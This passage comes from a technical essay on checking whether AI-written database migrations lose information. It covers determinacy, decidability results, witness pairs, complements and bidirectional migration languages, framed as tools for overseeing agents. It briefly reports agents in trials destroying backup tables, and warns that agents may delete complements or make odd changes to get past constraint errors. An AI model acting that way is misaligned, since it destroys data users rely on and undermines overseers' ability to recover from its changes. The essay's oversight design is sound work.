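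For example, merging the shop's plan codes turned the plan column into B, A, B, A, which could have come from 36 different originals. The query "which customers are on a B plan?" has the same answer in all 36, so the merge determines that query. It doesn't determine "which customers are on plan B2?", because the answer depends on which original was merged.

Now suppose the shop decides to stop keeping records of who bought what. An agent replaces the orders table with counts:

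`CREATE TABLE order_counts AS SELECT product, depot, COUNT(*) AS n FROM orders GROUP BY product, depot;`
`DROP TABLE orders;`

| product | depot | n |
|---|---|---|
| lamp | Lyon | 1 |
| lamp | Turin | 1 |
| desk | Lyon | 1 |
| chair | Turin | 1 |

The migration is very lossy because it discards the order numbers, customers, times and statuses. But suppose the shop has only two protected queries, the number of orders for each product and the number from each depot. Adding up n by product or by depot answers them correctly whatever the original orders were. The migration determines both queries, so the checker can let it through.

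If the shop also protects the number of different customers each depot has served, the migration fails the check. Omar and Ines each placed one of the two orders from Turin. If Omar had placed both, order_counts would be the same, but Turin would have served one customer instead of two. To prove that a migration loses an answer, a checker needs a witness pair like this one, in which the two instances give different answers to the query but are identical after the migration.

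Replacing ids with readable names can cause the same problem. Benedikt (2026), in *Interpolation and Query Rewriting*, gives the example of a university that hides its professors' ids from users and shows each student's advisor by last name. Users can still look up the name of any student's advisor. But they can't find all the students with an advisor in the history department, because a historian and a physicist may share a last name.

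### Surviving and being computable

The definition of determinacy doesn't mention recovering anything, but it turns out to be equivalent to one that does. Fan, Geerts and Zheng (2012), in *View Determinacy for Preserving Selected Information in Data Transformations*, consider a company that moves its customer database to another platform and wants to be able to retrieve the full set of customers afterwards. They call T invertible relative to Q if there is a query Q⁻¹ such that, for every instance I,

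Q(I) = Q⁻¹(T(I)).

They prove that T is invertible relative to Q exactly when T determines Q. If Q⁻¹ exists, two instances with the same result under T must have the same answer to Q, so T determines Q. Conversely, if T determines Q, we can define Q⁻¹ as the function that takes each result T(I) to the answer Q(I), because instances with the same result always have the same answer.

A program can always compute this Q⁻¹ by brute force. It tries possible databases until it finds one that T turns into the given result, then runs Q on that database. Determinacy means that Q gives the same answer on every match. This would take far too long on a real database, so in practice the shop needs to rewrite its old query as an ordinary query on the new tables.

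For order_counts, the rewriting is a simple sum. A rewriting can be much harder to find, as in an example by Foto Afrati that Nash and colleagues report, which we restate in terms of flights. An airline replaces its table of direct flights with two lists. One contains the pairs of cities connected by a route of exactly three flights, and the other contains the pairs connected by exactly four (a route may visit a city twice). This loses the direct flights, since a table with only Oslo–Paris and a table with only Lima–Quito both produce two empty lists.

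Suppose the protected query is for the pairs connected by exactly five flights. This looks hopeless, because no combination of threes and fours adds up to five. But the answer survives. There is a five-flight route from x to y exactly when there is some city z such that

- x reaches z in four flights, and
- every city that reaches z in three flights reaches y in four.

To see why, suppose there is a five-flight route from x to y, and let z be the last stop before y. Then x reaches z in four flights, and any city that reaches z in three can reach y in four. Conversely, suppose some z meets both conditions. The first stop on the route from x to z reaches z in three flights, so it reaches y in four. Adding the flight from x to that stop gets x to y in five.

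The rewriting depends on the word "every". Conjunctive queries can only look for combinations of matching rows, so none of them gives the right answer, and a tool that tried only these would wrongly report that the answer was lost. Nash and colleagues show that, for more expressive queries, some surviving answers can be computed only with the full power of a programming language.

Benedikt describes an algorithm that can extract the rewritten query, in polynomial time, from a suitable formal proof that a transformation determines a query. The proof has to cover infinite databases as well as finite ones.

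A checker could also have the agent supply the rewritten queries along with the migration, but it would have to verify them. *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* (2026) cites an industrial study in which language models proposed over 3,100 rewrites of production queries, and roughly a third returned different results from the originals.

*A Decidable Case of Query Determinacy* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2024) describes Blockaid, an existing access-control system for SQL. Its policies define the views of the data that a user may see, and it enforces them by checking a generalised form of determinacy. A migration checker could treat the new tables as the views and the protected queries as the user's queries, although no algorithm can decide determinacy for all queries.

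### Answers that must not survive

For erasure and anonymisation, a checker also needs a list of answers that must disappear. *Designing Private Data-Publishing Settings*, by Lee, Kanza and colleagues, specifies private information as a "secret query" and requires that nobody who sees the published data can learn any answer to it with certainty.

Published data can reveal some secrets even when it doesn't determine the full answer to the secret query. Suppose each customer's plan is secret, and the shop publishes only the digit of each plan code. A 1 could mean A1 or B1, so the digits don't determine every plan. But B3 is the only code with a 3, so anyone can identify the customers on B3. A stricter requirement, that the published data not determine any customer's plan, still allows good guesses. If the shop publishes only the letters and nearly all customers with a B are on B1, guessing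 B1 for each of them will nearly always be right.

The two lists can also conflict. If the protected answers together determine a secret one, no migration can satisfy both lists. For example, the tax authority might require the shop to keep old invoices with customers' names on them, while a customer asks it to erase every trace of her purchases. A checker could detect the conflict, but a person would have to resolve it.

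### Comparing whole schemas

Information capacity is an older criterion that compares two schemas without looking at a particular migration. *The Use of Information Capacity in Schema Integration and Translation* (Miller, Ioannidis and Ramakrishnan, 1993) says that one schema dominates another if the other's instances can be transformed into its own without loss. If a new schema doesn't dominate the old one, every migration to it is lossy, and a checker can warn the agent before it writes any SQL.

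Sometimes counting is enough to show that a migration must lose information. Hull's *Relative Information Capacity of Simple Relational Database Schemata* compares a table that has two columns of names and one of numbers with a table that has one column of names and two of numbers. With three possible names and two possible numbers, the first table has 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible rows and therefore 2^18 = 262,144 possible instances (sets of rows). The second has 12 possible rows and only 4,096 instances. Unless a migration from the first table to the second invents new values, it must give some different instances the same result.

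A positive result is much less useful, because the lossless transformation can be absurd. Miller and colleagues point out that even an infinite list pairing old instances with new ones arbitrarily would satisfy the definition. Restricting the theory to generic mappings, which treat data values alike, rules out arithmetic tricks such as packing two numbers into one, but still allows some strange encodings.

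Groz and colleagues, who have returned to Hull's line of research after what they call 40 dormant years, give a construction that we can apply to a staff table. Each employee has at most one manager. Ann reports to Bo, and Bo reports to Cy. The new schema has a rule that everyone who appears in one column must also appear in the other. Ann manages nobody and Cy has no manager, so the table breaks the rule. The construction fixes this by making everyone who manages nobody their own manager, and making everyone without a manager report to all of those people:

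| employee | manager | |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | Bo | original |
| Bo | Cy | original |
| Ann | Ann | added |
| Cy | Ann | added |

Groz and colleagues prove that the original rows can always be worked out from the result, so the transformation is lossless. But the new table lists Cy, who runs the company, as reporting to its most junior employee. An agent might make a similar change to get past a constraint error.

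In an even stranger case from Hull, a single table with four columns dominates a schema of 100 tables, although the two seem to have no meaningful connection. Hull concludes that dominance is too broad to tell whether two schemas are really related. In response, *Schema Equivalence in Heterogeneous Systems* (Miller, Ioannidis and Ramakrishnan, 1994) tests for equivalence with sequences of small structural changes, each with a clear meaning.

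Determinacy has the same weakness, because Q⁻¹ can be any function. The staff migration is lossless, so it determines every query on the old table. But an application that ran its old query for Cy's manager would get "Ann". The protected answers are safe only if the applications switch to correctly rewritten queries.

### Where the protected list comes from

The easiest queries to collect are the ones that applications already run, which a program can find in the source code or the database's log. But a log from the past month could miss the queries behind an annual report. Many applications also use `SELECT *`, which fetches every column. If the list contains `SELECT *` for every table, it protects the whole database, and the checker again flags corrected spelling.

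Retention laws can require a company to keep records that none of its programs read. Someone has to write queries for these requirements and for the reports that staff put together by hand. The agent that writes the migration shouldn't be the only one to list the queries, because if it has misunderstood the data, it may leave out a query that its migration would break.

People may find it hard to list everything they need, but they can often answer a specific question. Miller and colleagues suggest that tools should work out which assumptions a change relies on and ask the designer about them. In one of their examples, a designer merges a table of students and a table of instructors, each keyed by name, into a table of people. The merge is safe only if a shared name always means the same person, so the tool should ask whether a student and an instructor who are both called A. Walker could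 be different people.

No list can include questions that nobody has thought of yet. In *Identifiability of Relational Queries in Multi-View Pretraining*, Thapa and Hernández (2026) describe a company whose billing system identifies customers by email address and whose support system uses customer codes. If nobody has recorded which code belongs to which address, the company can't tell whether a customer with an overdue invoice also has an urgent support ticket. Knowing that each address has only one code doesn't help without the actual pairs.

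A more capable model can't solve this problem. Thapa and Hernández prove that, for a query like this, any method that uses only the remaining data will be wrong at least half the time on one of the two databases in some witness pair. They also give an algorithm that looks for the smallest addition that would make the query answerable. Here, that addition is a table linking addresses to codes. A checker could use the algorithm to suggest what a migration should keep, but only if someone had already put the query on the list.

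A safer approach might be to protect everything by default and have people declare the losses they want. For the spelling correction, the protected query would return the whole database with "Tuirn" changed to "Turin". This query can be answered from the database after the agent's UPDATE, so the checker would approve the UPDATE. If the agent had written `WHERE depot LIKE 'Tu%'` and the shop also had a depot in Tunis, the UPDATE would change "Tunis" to "Turin" as well. The checker would flag that UPDATE even if nobody had ever run a query about Tunis.

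## Which of these tests can a computer decide?

A yes-or-no question is decidable if there is a program that always stops and always gives the right answer. Some of the tests in the previous sections are decidable and fast, some are decidable but can be slow, and for others no such program can exist. This is the worst case for each:

| What the checker is given | Question | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
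| A split and functional dependencies | Does joining the parts restore the table? | polynomial time |
| A split and multivalued dependencies | Does joining the parts restore the table? | NP-hard |
| General dependencies | Do they imply a further dependency? | undecidable |
| st-tgds | Is there a Fagin-inverse? | coNP-complete |
| st-tgds that invent no values, and a reverse mapping of the same kind | Is the reverse mapping a recovery? | coNP-complete |
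| Any st-tgds and a reverse mapping | Is the reverse mapping a recovery? | undecidable |
| New tables defined by conjunctive queries, and an old conjunctive query | Can a conjunctive query on the new tables replace the old one? | NP-complete |
| New tables defined by conjunctive queries, and an old conjunctive query | Do the new tables determine the old answer? | undecidable |
| A migration in relational algebra | Is it lossless? | undecidable |
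| A function of one 32-bit column | Is it lossless? | about 4.3 billion evaluations |
| Arbitrary code | Is it lossless? | undecidable |

Except in the table's row about the 32-bit column, the time depends on the size of the migration and its constraints, not on the number of rows in the database. Every "yes" answer to an NP-complete problem has a short proof that a program can check quickly, but finding the proof may take very long. For a coNP-complete problem, every "no" answer has such a proof. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones. The known methods for all three can take exponential time, which may still be acceptable for a migration with five short rules. Some special cases are easier than the table suggests. Loizou and Thanisch prove in *Losslessness and project-join constructibility in relational databases* that polynomial time is enough for one class of multivalued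 dependencies.

### How large can a counterexample be?

A program can always search for a witness pair by applying the migration to both members of each pair of databases, from small to large, and comparing the results. If the migration is lossy, the search eventually finds a pair. If we know how large the smallest witness pair could be, the program can stop once it has tried every pair up to that size. Without that limit, the search never ends when the migration is lossless.

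Fagin and Nash found such a limit for mappings made of st-tgds. Every mapping without a Fagin-inverse has a counterexample made up of a source row A and a set of source rows that doesn't contain A but requires everything in the target that A requires. The set needs at most n₁ × n₂ rows, where n₁ is the number of target rows that A requires and n₂ is the largest number of source rows that any single rule reads.

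The earlier mapping sorts newsletter readers and buyers into contacts, customers and overlap. If A is "Ann is a reader", the mapping requires one target row, Ann in contacts, so n₁ = 1. The overlap rule reads two source rows, so n₂ = 2. For this A, a checker therefore has to try sets of at most two rows, and it soon finds the earlier counterexample, "Ann is a buyer".

The number of sets to try can still grow exponentially with the size of the mapping. Fagin showed in 2006 that the problem is coNP-hard, but did not know whether it was decidable. The size limit means that it is. The problem is also coNP-complete, because a counterexample of limited size is a short proof that no inverse exists.

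### Checking a proposed way back

An agent may supply a reverse mapping along with its migration. Checking whether that mapping works can be much harder than finding out whether any inverse exists.

A computer can still decide whether a reverse mapping is a recovery if the forward rules invent no values. Arenas and colleagues prove that, in that case, any reverse mapping that is not a recovery fails on some source with at most k × k' rows, where k is the most rows any forward rule reads and k' is the most any reverse rule reads. For the shop that copied its active and archived customers into one contacts table, every rule reads one row, so it is enough to check sources with one row. The faulty reverse rule, which treated every contact as active, fails on a source containing one archived customer.

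If the reverse rules may invent values, the problem becomes one level harder (Π₂ᵖ-complete), because for every small source the checker must also search for values that could replace the invented ones. If the forward rules may invent values as well, the problem is undecidable, and so is checking whether a reverse mapping is a Fagin-inverse, a quasi-inverse or a maximum recovery.

Arenas, Pérez and Riveros (2009) give the proof in an online appendix. The proof uses a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer program. The machine reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. The forward mapping copies two source tables, D and T, and adds tables that describe a run of the machine. For each statement about the run, such as "at time x the machine is at cell y", the mapping creates a new value that stands for true or false.

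The reverse mapping copies D and T back. It also has many rules of the form "if the run breaks one of the machine's instructions, or reaches the final state, then D contains a row with the same value twice". If D has no such row, the round trip can return the original only if the invented values can be filled in to describe a correct run that doesn't reach the final state. A source with more values allows a longer run. So the reverse mapping is a recovery exactly when the machine never reaches its final state, and no program can decide that for every machine.

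The forward mapping in this proof copies both tables in full, and the two rules that copy them back are a Fagin-inverse, so it loses no information. All the difficulty comes from the proposed reverse mapping. A checker could therefore establish that a migration loses nothing and still be unable to tell whether the agent's Down file restores the data.

### An ordinary SQL migration that no program can judge

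Relational algebra, the core of SQL, consists of operations for selecting rows, choosing columns, joining tables, and taking unions and differences. It has no loops or arithmetic, but no program can decide for every migration written in it whether the migration is lossless.

Take a table R, a second table B with one column of numbers, and any relational-algebra query Q that reads only R. Build a migration that always keeps R, but keeps B only if Q finds nothing:

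T(R, B) = (R, B) if Q(R) = ∅
T(R, B) = (R, ∅) if Q(R) ≠ ∅

In SQL this is a single statement, with the text of Q in place of the dots:

`DELETE FROM b WHERE EXISTS (...)`

It can also be written in relational algebra, by pairing every row of B with every row of Q(R), keeping only the column from B, and subtracting the result from B. If Q(R) is empty, there are no pairs, so B is unchanged. Otherwise, every row of B appears in some pair, so the subtraction removes them all.

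This migration is lossless exactly when Q returns nothing on every finite R. If Q never returns anything, T changes nothing, so different databases stay different. If Q returns a row on some finite table R₀, then T turns two different databases, (R₀, {1}) and (R₀, {2}), into (R₀, ∅), so they are a witness pair and T is lossy.

A program that could decide whether such migrations are lossless could therefore also decide whether a query is empty on every finite database. Trakhtenbrot's theorem of 1950 shows that no program can decide this. Pichler (2011), in *Database Theory*, presents the theorem for first-order logic, which can express the same queries as relational algebra.

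The reason is that a database can hold the log of a computation. Suppose one table records the symbol in each cell of a Turing machine's tape at each step, and another records the machine's state and position. A query can check that the log begins correctly, that each step follows from the one before, and that the machine stops at the end. Each check compares only a few rows at a time, so the query needs no loop. Let Q return a row exactly when the log passes every check. Then Q returns a row on some finite database exactly when the machine stops, so deciding whether Q can ever return a row would solve the halting problem, which is undecidable even for machines that start with an empty tape. With a suitable encoding, a single two-column table can hold the log.

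The proof also works without the DELETE. Whenever Q returns a row, `UPDATE b SET n = 0 WHERE EXISTS (...)` turns both table {1} and table {2} into {0} without removing any rows.

Nash and colleagues use nearly the same construction for determinacy. They define a new table that shows R only if a logical sentence about the other tables is true, and ask whether this new table determines the contents of R. It does if and only if the sentence is true in every finite database, so determinacy is undecidable for first-order queries.

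Migrations in a general programming language are no easier. By Rice's theorem, if some programs compute a function with a certain property and others don't, no algorithm can tell for every program which kind it is. Being lossless is such a property. It doesn't help to know that the program always finishes, as we can see from a migration that replaces each positive whole number n as follows:

1. Run some fixed Turing machine for n steps.
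2. If the machine has stopped by then, store 0.
3. Otherwise, store n.

The migration finishes on every input. If the machine never stops, every number stays the same. If it stops after, say, 500 steps, every number from 500 up becomes 0. To tell whether the migration changes any numbers, a checker would have to solve the halting problem.

Real databases have limited storage, so a program could in principle try every possible pair. This is little help, because a column of 1,000 32-bit integers has 2^32,000 possible contents, a number with more than 9,600 digits.

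### Deciding whether particular answers survive

The problem might be easier if the checker protects only certain queries, and if those queries and the migration are simple. Conjunctive queries, which use no "or" or "not", are a natural place to start.

Nash and colleagues left open whether determinacy is decidable for conjunctive queries. *The Hunt for a Red Spider* (2015) proved that it is undecidable if databases may be infinite. *Red Spider Meets a Rainworm* (Gogacz and Marcinkowski, 2016) proved the same for finite databases, the case that matters for a migration.

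A stricter question is decidable. Benedikt, Kikot and colleagues (2020), in *On Monotonic Determinacy and Rewritability For Recursive Queries and Views*, define monotonic determinacy, which requires that, for all old databases I and J,

T(I) ⊆ T(J) implies Q(I) ⊆ Q(J).

So if one database gives every new row that another gives, it must also give every protected answer that the other gives. For conjunctive queries, this condition holds exactly when some conjunctive query on the new tables computes the old answer, and checking the condition is NP-complete. Fan and colleagues describe how to find that query when one exists. Suppose an agent replaces the shop's orders table with the pairs of product and depot that occur in it, and the shop wants to protect the query "which products have shipped from both Lyon and Turin?"

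1. Write the query as a tiny database, with placeholders for unknown values. Here it has two orders for product p, order i from Lyon and order j from Turin.
2. Apply the migration, which gives (p, Lyon) and (p, Turin).
3. Rebuild orders from these pairs, with new placeholders for everything the migration dropped. This gives order i' for p from Lyon and order j' for p from Turin.
4. Run the old query on the rebuilt orders. It returns p, so the answer survives, and the new query is "which products are paired with both Lyon and Turin?"

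If the protected query asks for the numbers of all orders from Lyon, the last step returns i' instead of i, so no conjunctive query on the new table can replace the protected query.

The test can fail at the last step even when the answer survives, as it would in the earlier airline example, where no conjunctive query can compute the answer. A checker can rely on the test when it succeeds, but needs a witness pair before it can report a loss.

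Fan and colleagues give exact tests for some simpler migrations. Suppose the migration only drops columns from one table, and the protected conjunctive query reads only that table and has no redundant conditions. The query's answer survives exactly when the migration keeps every column that the query returns, compares with a fixed value or uses to match rows. If a needed column is missing, their method constructs a witness pair from the query. Their test also handles migrations that combine rows from several tables, and it still runs in polynomial time. If the migration also selects rows, the problem is NP-complete in general but solvable in polynomial time for queries without redundant conditions.

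Their tests assume that the schema has no constraints. A witness pair might contain two orders with the same id, which the shop's key forbids, so a checker has to confirm that both databases satisfy the constraints before it reports a loss. *Monotone Rewritability and the Analysis of Queries, Views, and Rules* (2024) proves that even monotonic determinacy becomes undecidable when constraints combine fairly simple rules, such as rules that read a single row and rules that carry only one value from left to right.

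Allowing "or" can also make determinacy undecidable. Determinacy is decidable for queries about routes of a fixed length, like those in the airline example. But *The First Order Truth behind Undecidability of Regular Path Queries Determinacy* (2018) proves that it is undecidable for finite unions of path queries, which ordinary SQL can express without recursion.

### SQL counts duplicates

These results treat the answer to a query as a set, but SQL keeps duplicate rows unless the query removes them. Keeping duplicates can change whether an answer survives. *Determinacy of Real Conjunctive Queries. The Boolean Case* (Kwiecień, Marcinkowski and Ostropolski-Nalewaja, 2021) gives an example that we can restate with lamps. One table lists the suppliers of each product, another the depots that stock it, and a third the employees at each depot. A migration keeps two queries, one that returns "lamp"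 once for each combination of supplier and depot, and one that returns it once for each combination of depot and employee. The protected query returns it once for each combination of supplier, depot and employee.

| | Suppliers | Depots | Employees per depot | Supplier–depot | Depot–employee | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance I | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Instance J | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

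Without duplicates, the protected query returns "lamp" exactly when both of the other queries do, so its answer can be recovered from theirs. With duplicates, the two instances are a witness pair, because the migration gives the same counts for both but the protected query returns two rows for one instance and four for the other.

Duplicates can also preserve an answer that would otherwise be lost. If a shop keeps the number of payments and the combined number of payments and refunds, it can subtract to find the number of refunds. If it knows only whether each number is above zero, it often can't tell whether there were any refunds.

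When duplicates count, Kwiecień and colleagues prove that determinacy is decidable for conjunctive queries that return only a number, and undecidable once unions of such queries are allowed. They leave open whether it is decidable for conjunctive queries that return columns of data, which make up most of what an application runs. According to *Attacking Diophantus* (2026), it was still unknown in September 2026 whether a program can decide an even more basic question, which is whether one conjunctive query always returns at least as many copies of every row as another. Ordinary SQL keeps duplicates, so a checker that applied the set-based theorems to it could pass a migration that changes a protected total.

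### Checking one column at a time

Many of the changes in the shop apply the same function f to every value in one column. They round a balance, shorten a plan code or convert a type. For these, a checker can ignore the rest of the database at first and look for two permitted values that collide:

x ≠ y and f(x) = f(y).

If there is no collision, the migration is lossless, because each new value comes from only one old value. If two old values x and y collide, then two single-row tables that are identical except that one contains x and the other y are a witness pair, provided the constraints permit both tables. The constraints may rule out such a pair. For example, if another column always holds a copy of the same number as text, the two rows would also differ there, and the change would lose nothing.

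For a small type, the checker can try every value. A 16-bit integer has 65,536 possible values and a 32-bit integer has 4,294,967,296. To detect collisions among 32-bit results, the checker can keep one bit for each possible result and set that bit when the result first occurs, which takes 512 megabytes of memory.

Suppose an agent changes an integer column to PostgreSQL's type "real", a 32-bit floating-point number. Both types take up 32 bits, but "real" uses some of them to record how large the number is, which leaves 24 binary digits of precision. It can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, exactly. The next whole number, 16,777,217, needs 25 binary digits. It lies halfway between the two nearest values that the type can store, 16,777,216 and 16,777,218, and the standard rounding rule picks 16,777,216, so the two integers become the same number.

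The gaps widen as numbers get larger, and just above two billion the type can store only every 128th whole number. The 4,294,967,296 integers become 150,994,945 different floating-point numbers, so on average about 28 integers share each result. If the column holds order numbers, the database may not raise an error even if the column is a key. For example, if a table has order 16,777,217 but no order 16,777,216, the change gives that order the wrong number without creating a duplicate.

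Here are some similar conversions in PostgreSQL, where "bigint" is a 64-bit integer and "double precision" is a 64-bit floating-point number:

| Conversion | Lossless? | Colliding values |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit integer to real | yes | |
| 32-bit integer to real | no | 16,777,216 and 16,777,217 |
| 32-bit integer to real, with a constraint that limits values to 0–16,777,216 | yes | |
| 32-bit integer to double precision | yes | |
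| bigint to double precision | no | 9,007,199,254,740,992 and 9,007,199,254,740,993 |

Trying every value in a 64-bit column would take about 585 years at a billion values a second. A constraint solver, a program that searches for values meeting a list of conditions, can often find the answer much faster because it rules out large groups of values at once. The checker gives the solver the collision conditions and the column's constraints. If the solver finds values for x and y, they form the witness pair. If it proves that there are none, the migration is lossless. The solver may also run out of time, because the problem can be very hard for complicated functions even though the number of values is finite.

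A solver doesn't need a limit on the values if the question involves only addition, comparison and multiplication by fixed numbers, because such questions are decidable for all whole numbers. The price changes in the first section are an example. With amounts in cents, a 10% rise means computing (11x + 5) ÷ 10 and dropping the remainder, and a 10% cut does the same with (9x + 5) ÷ 10. A solver could prove the first lossless and find a collision in the second.

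The same approach works if the function reads several columns. For the two name columns, the solver looks for two different pairs of names that give the same text when joined with a space. The approach requires each new row to depend on only one old row, so it can't handle the statement with EXISTS above.

### Lossless, lossy or undetermined

Undecidability means that no checker can be right about every migration, but a checker can still be right whenever it gives a definite answer. Such a checker needs three verdicts: "lossless", "lossy, with a witness pair" and "undetermined". It is sound if the first two are always correct.

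A sound checker might work like this:

1. If each new row depends on only one old row, ask a solver for a collision.
2. If the migration splits a table, run the chase with the constraints that the database enforces.
3. If neither method gives a verdict, generate small databases that satisfy the constraints, run the migration on them and look for two that give the same result.
4. If that finds nothing either, return "undetermined".

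The third step must never return "lossless", however many databases it tries. Suppose an agent writes this statement to clear out old notes once a shop gets busy:

`DELETE FROM notes WHERE (SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders) > 1000`

The statement changes nothing on any database with 1,000 or fewer orders. The smallest witness pair has 1,001 orders, so a search that stopped at ten rows per table would miss it.

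A search of small databases can still find many losses. All eight changes to the shop in the first section have a witness pair with at most two rows in any table. Six need only one row, such as a customer who is on plan A1 in one instance and plan A2 in the other. For the merged duplicates, two customers with balances of 1 and 2 give the same result as two with balances of 2 and 1. For the split orders table, one lamp order from Lyon and one from Turin are enough, with the depots swapped in the second instance. But the search has to try the right values, and it would miss the lost time zones if every timestamp it generated had the same offset.

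A "lossless" verdict requires more trust in the checker than a witness pair does. Anyone can confirm a witness pair by running the migration on two tiny databases, even if the checker that found it has bugs. But a "lossless" verdict depends on whether the checker modelled the database correctly. If it overlooks a trigger, which is code that the database runs automatically when a row changes, it could pass an UPDATE that overwrites data in another table.

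We can't work out from the theorems how often a checker would have to return "undetermined". A checker that always did so would be sound but useless. To measure how often a better one does, someone would have to run it on a large collection of real migration files and count the verdicts. The count would depend partly on how people write migrations. A type change written in SQL is explicit enough for a solver to work on, but the checker may be unable to analyse the same change inside a Python script that loops over the rows and calls an outside service.

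## Can migrations be written so that the way back is known?

An oversight layer can require agents to write migrations in a small language whose operations have known inverses. The checker then only has to recognise each operation, instead of working out what a Python script does to every row.

Database researchers call such operations schema modification operators. The best-known set belongs to PRISM, a system that Carlo Curino, Hyun Moon and Carlo Zaniolo introduced in 2008. *Schema Evolution in Wikipedia*, by Curino, Moon and colleagues, lists eleven operators. Six create, drop, rename, copy, merge or divide tables, and five add, drop, rename, copy or move columns. Each operator changes the schema and the data together. ADD COLUMN can fill the new column with values computed from the old ones, so joining the shop's two name columns takes three operations: add full_name, drop first_name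 and drop last_name.

PRISM keeps old applications working by using inverses to rewrite queries written for the old tables as queries on the new ones. *Synthesizing Database Programs for Schema Refactoring* (2019) points out that this only works if the operators are invertible. But in this literature, an operator called "invertible" may not have an inverse that restores all the data. *Enhanced Inversion of Schema Evolution with Provenance* (2022) sorts 15 common operators into four classes, and only in the first does every operator have an exact inverse. For the other classes it also considers quasi-inverses, which can bring a dropped column back empty.

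### Storing what an operator would lose

InVerDa is a system that lets old and new versions of a schema exist side by side over the same data. Herrmann, Voigt and colleagues (2016), in *Living in Parallel Realities*, describe its language, BiDEL, whose operators work in both directions. Applications can read and write through any version, so InVerDa can't let an operator discard something that an older version still shows. Where a plain migration would lose information, InVerDa stores the missing part in auxiliary tables:

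| Operation | What a plain migration loses | What InVerDa stores |
|---|---|---|
| Rename a table or column | nothing | nothing |
| DROP COLUMN | the column's values | each row's old value |
| SPLIT a table's rows by two conditions | rows that meet neither condition | those rows |
| MERGE the rows of two tables | which table each row came from | the exceptions to a rule for telling them apart |
| DECOMPOSE into two tables with a shared key | nothing | nothing |
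| DECOMPOSE into two unlinked tables | which halves belonged together | the pairs of row identifiers |
| Inner JOIN on a shared key | rows without a partner | those rows |

Suppose an agent divides the shop's orders by status:

`SPLIT TABLE orders INTO to_send WITH status IN ('paid', 'packed'), sent WITH status = 'shipped'`

Order 104 is cancelled, so it belongs in neither of the new tables. Handwritten SQL that filled those tables and dropped the old one would lose the order, but InVerDa puts it in an auxiliary table. In the earlier example, the new version would show the emails and discount codes as two unlinked lists, but InVerDa would still record in an auxiliary table which address went with which code.

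Let f turn the old tables into the new ones plus any auxiliary tables, and let g do the reverse. BiDEL's operators satisfy two conditions for all old data D and new data E, if we compare only the tables that users can see:

g(f(D)) = D
f(g(E)) = E

Herrmann and colleagues prove these conditions for each operator. For SPLIT, the rules for rebuilding the old table simplify to two. One returns the original rows that met the first condition and the other returns the original rows that didn't, so together they return every original row and nothing else. The conditions also hold for any sequence of operators, so an overseer who trusts InVerDa doesn't need a new proof for each script.

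In the evaluation, creating a new version of a small task-management database took 3 lines of BiDEL or 359 lines of handwritten SQL. Moving the stored data to the new layout took 1 line of BiDEL or 182 lines of SQL. With 100,000 tasks, the generated code was at most 4% slower than the SQL, which Herrmann and colleagues had optimised by hand. The slowdown can be much larger over a long history of versions. On data from a Wikipedia edition, read times differed by up to two orders of magnitude depending on which version's layout held the data, because reading added columns required joins with auxiliary tables. The evaluation didn't measure how much storage those tables took up.

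### Complements

The general idea behind the auxiliary tables is older. In *Update Semantics of Relational Views* (1981), François Bancilhon and Nicolas Spyratos define what they call a complement. A complement of a transformation T is a second function C of the original database such that, for all permitted instances I and J,

T(I) = T(J) and C(I) = C(J) together imply I = J.

So a migration that stores both T(I) and C(I) is lossless even if T alone is not. Every transformation has a complement, since a full copy of the original is one, but a much smaller one often exists.

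For the merged plan codes, the digit is a complement of the letter:

| id | Old plan | After the merge | Complement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B2 | B | 2 |
| 2 | A1 | A | 1 |
| 3 | B1 | B | 1 |
| 4 | A2 | A | 2 |

The agent can store it with one extra statement before the update:

`CREATE TABLE plan_digits AS SELECT id, right(plan, 1) AS digit FROM customers;`
`UPDATE customers SET plan = left(plan, 1);`

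Combining each letter with its digit restores the old code. Three old codes become B, so the complement needs at least three different values and could hardly be smaller than these digits.

For the joined names, storing the length of the first name is enough to recover both parts. "Mary Ann Lee" with the number 8 gives "Mary Ann" and "Lee", and with the number 4 it gives "Mary" and "Ann Lee". We can store less by splitting every name at its first space and recording only the exceptions. In the shop, the complement is then a single row that gives customer 1 the number 8. If either name is NULL, SQL makes the full name NULL, so the complement has to hold both original names for that customer. InVerDa would keep both old columns for every customer, because it stores whatever DROP COLUMN removes without checking what the new column already contains.

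An oversight layer can let a lossy change run instead of blocking it, on condition that the same transaction stores a complement. For an UPDATE that leaves the keys unchanged, a program can do this automatically by copying the old version of every row the statement changes. For the forgotten WHERE clause, that means three rows, since order 103 already had the status "shipped". The status column would still be wrong until someone noticed, but the shop could recover the correct values. The overseer wouldn't have to guess whether the agent meant to update every order.

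Requiring a complement for every migration would be a mistake, though. If a customer asks the shop to erase her data, the complement contains the data she wanted erased. Similarly, if the shop anonymises a dataset, the complement is a list that can be used to identify everyone in it again.

Complements also look like clutter, so an agent may delete them. Agents in the trials by Kaya and colleagues sometimes destroyed a backup table, and an agent tidying the shop's database next month could easily do the same to plan_digits. The complement should therefore be stored where the agent's account can't delete it.

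Keeping auxiliary tables forever is undesirable too. In *Seamless Database Evolution for Cloud Applications*, Mohapatra, Herrmann and colleagues use InVerDa to run an old and a new version of an application together while developers test the new one. Once the data has moved to the new layout, the old tables and the auxiliary tables can be deleted, and the old version stops working. The loss becomes permanent only at that point. A person overseeing the migration can therefore approve one clean-up step after the tests instead of judging the whole migration in advance.

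### When the data changes after the migration

A complement describes the data at the time of the migration. Suppose a customer on plan B3 later moves from B to A. The digit stored in the complement is still 3, but there is no plan A3. Bancilhon and Spyratos allow a change to the result only if some permitted original matches both the new result and the old complement. Under that rule, the shop would have to refuse the customer's sensible request.

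Lenses are a more flexible way to handle later changes. A lens is a pair of functions. The function get takes a source s and returns a view of it, and put takes an edited view v and the old source s and returns an updated source. A well-behaved lens obeys two laws:

put(get(s), s) = s
get(put(v, s)) = v

By the first law, putting back an unedited view changes nothing. By the second, every edit to the view survives the trip.

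Horn, Fowler and Cheney (2020), in *Language-Integrated Updatable Views*, use a table of albums that we can turn into a small example. Let get return only the albums with a quantity of at least 3:

| Album | Quantity | In the view? |
|---|---|---|
| Disintegration | 6 | yes |
| Show | 3 | yes |
| Galore | 1 | no |
| Paris | 4 | yes |

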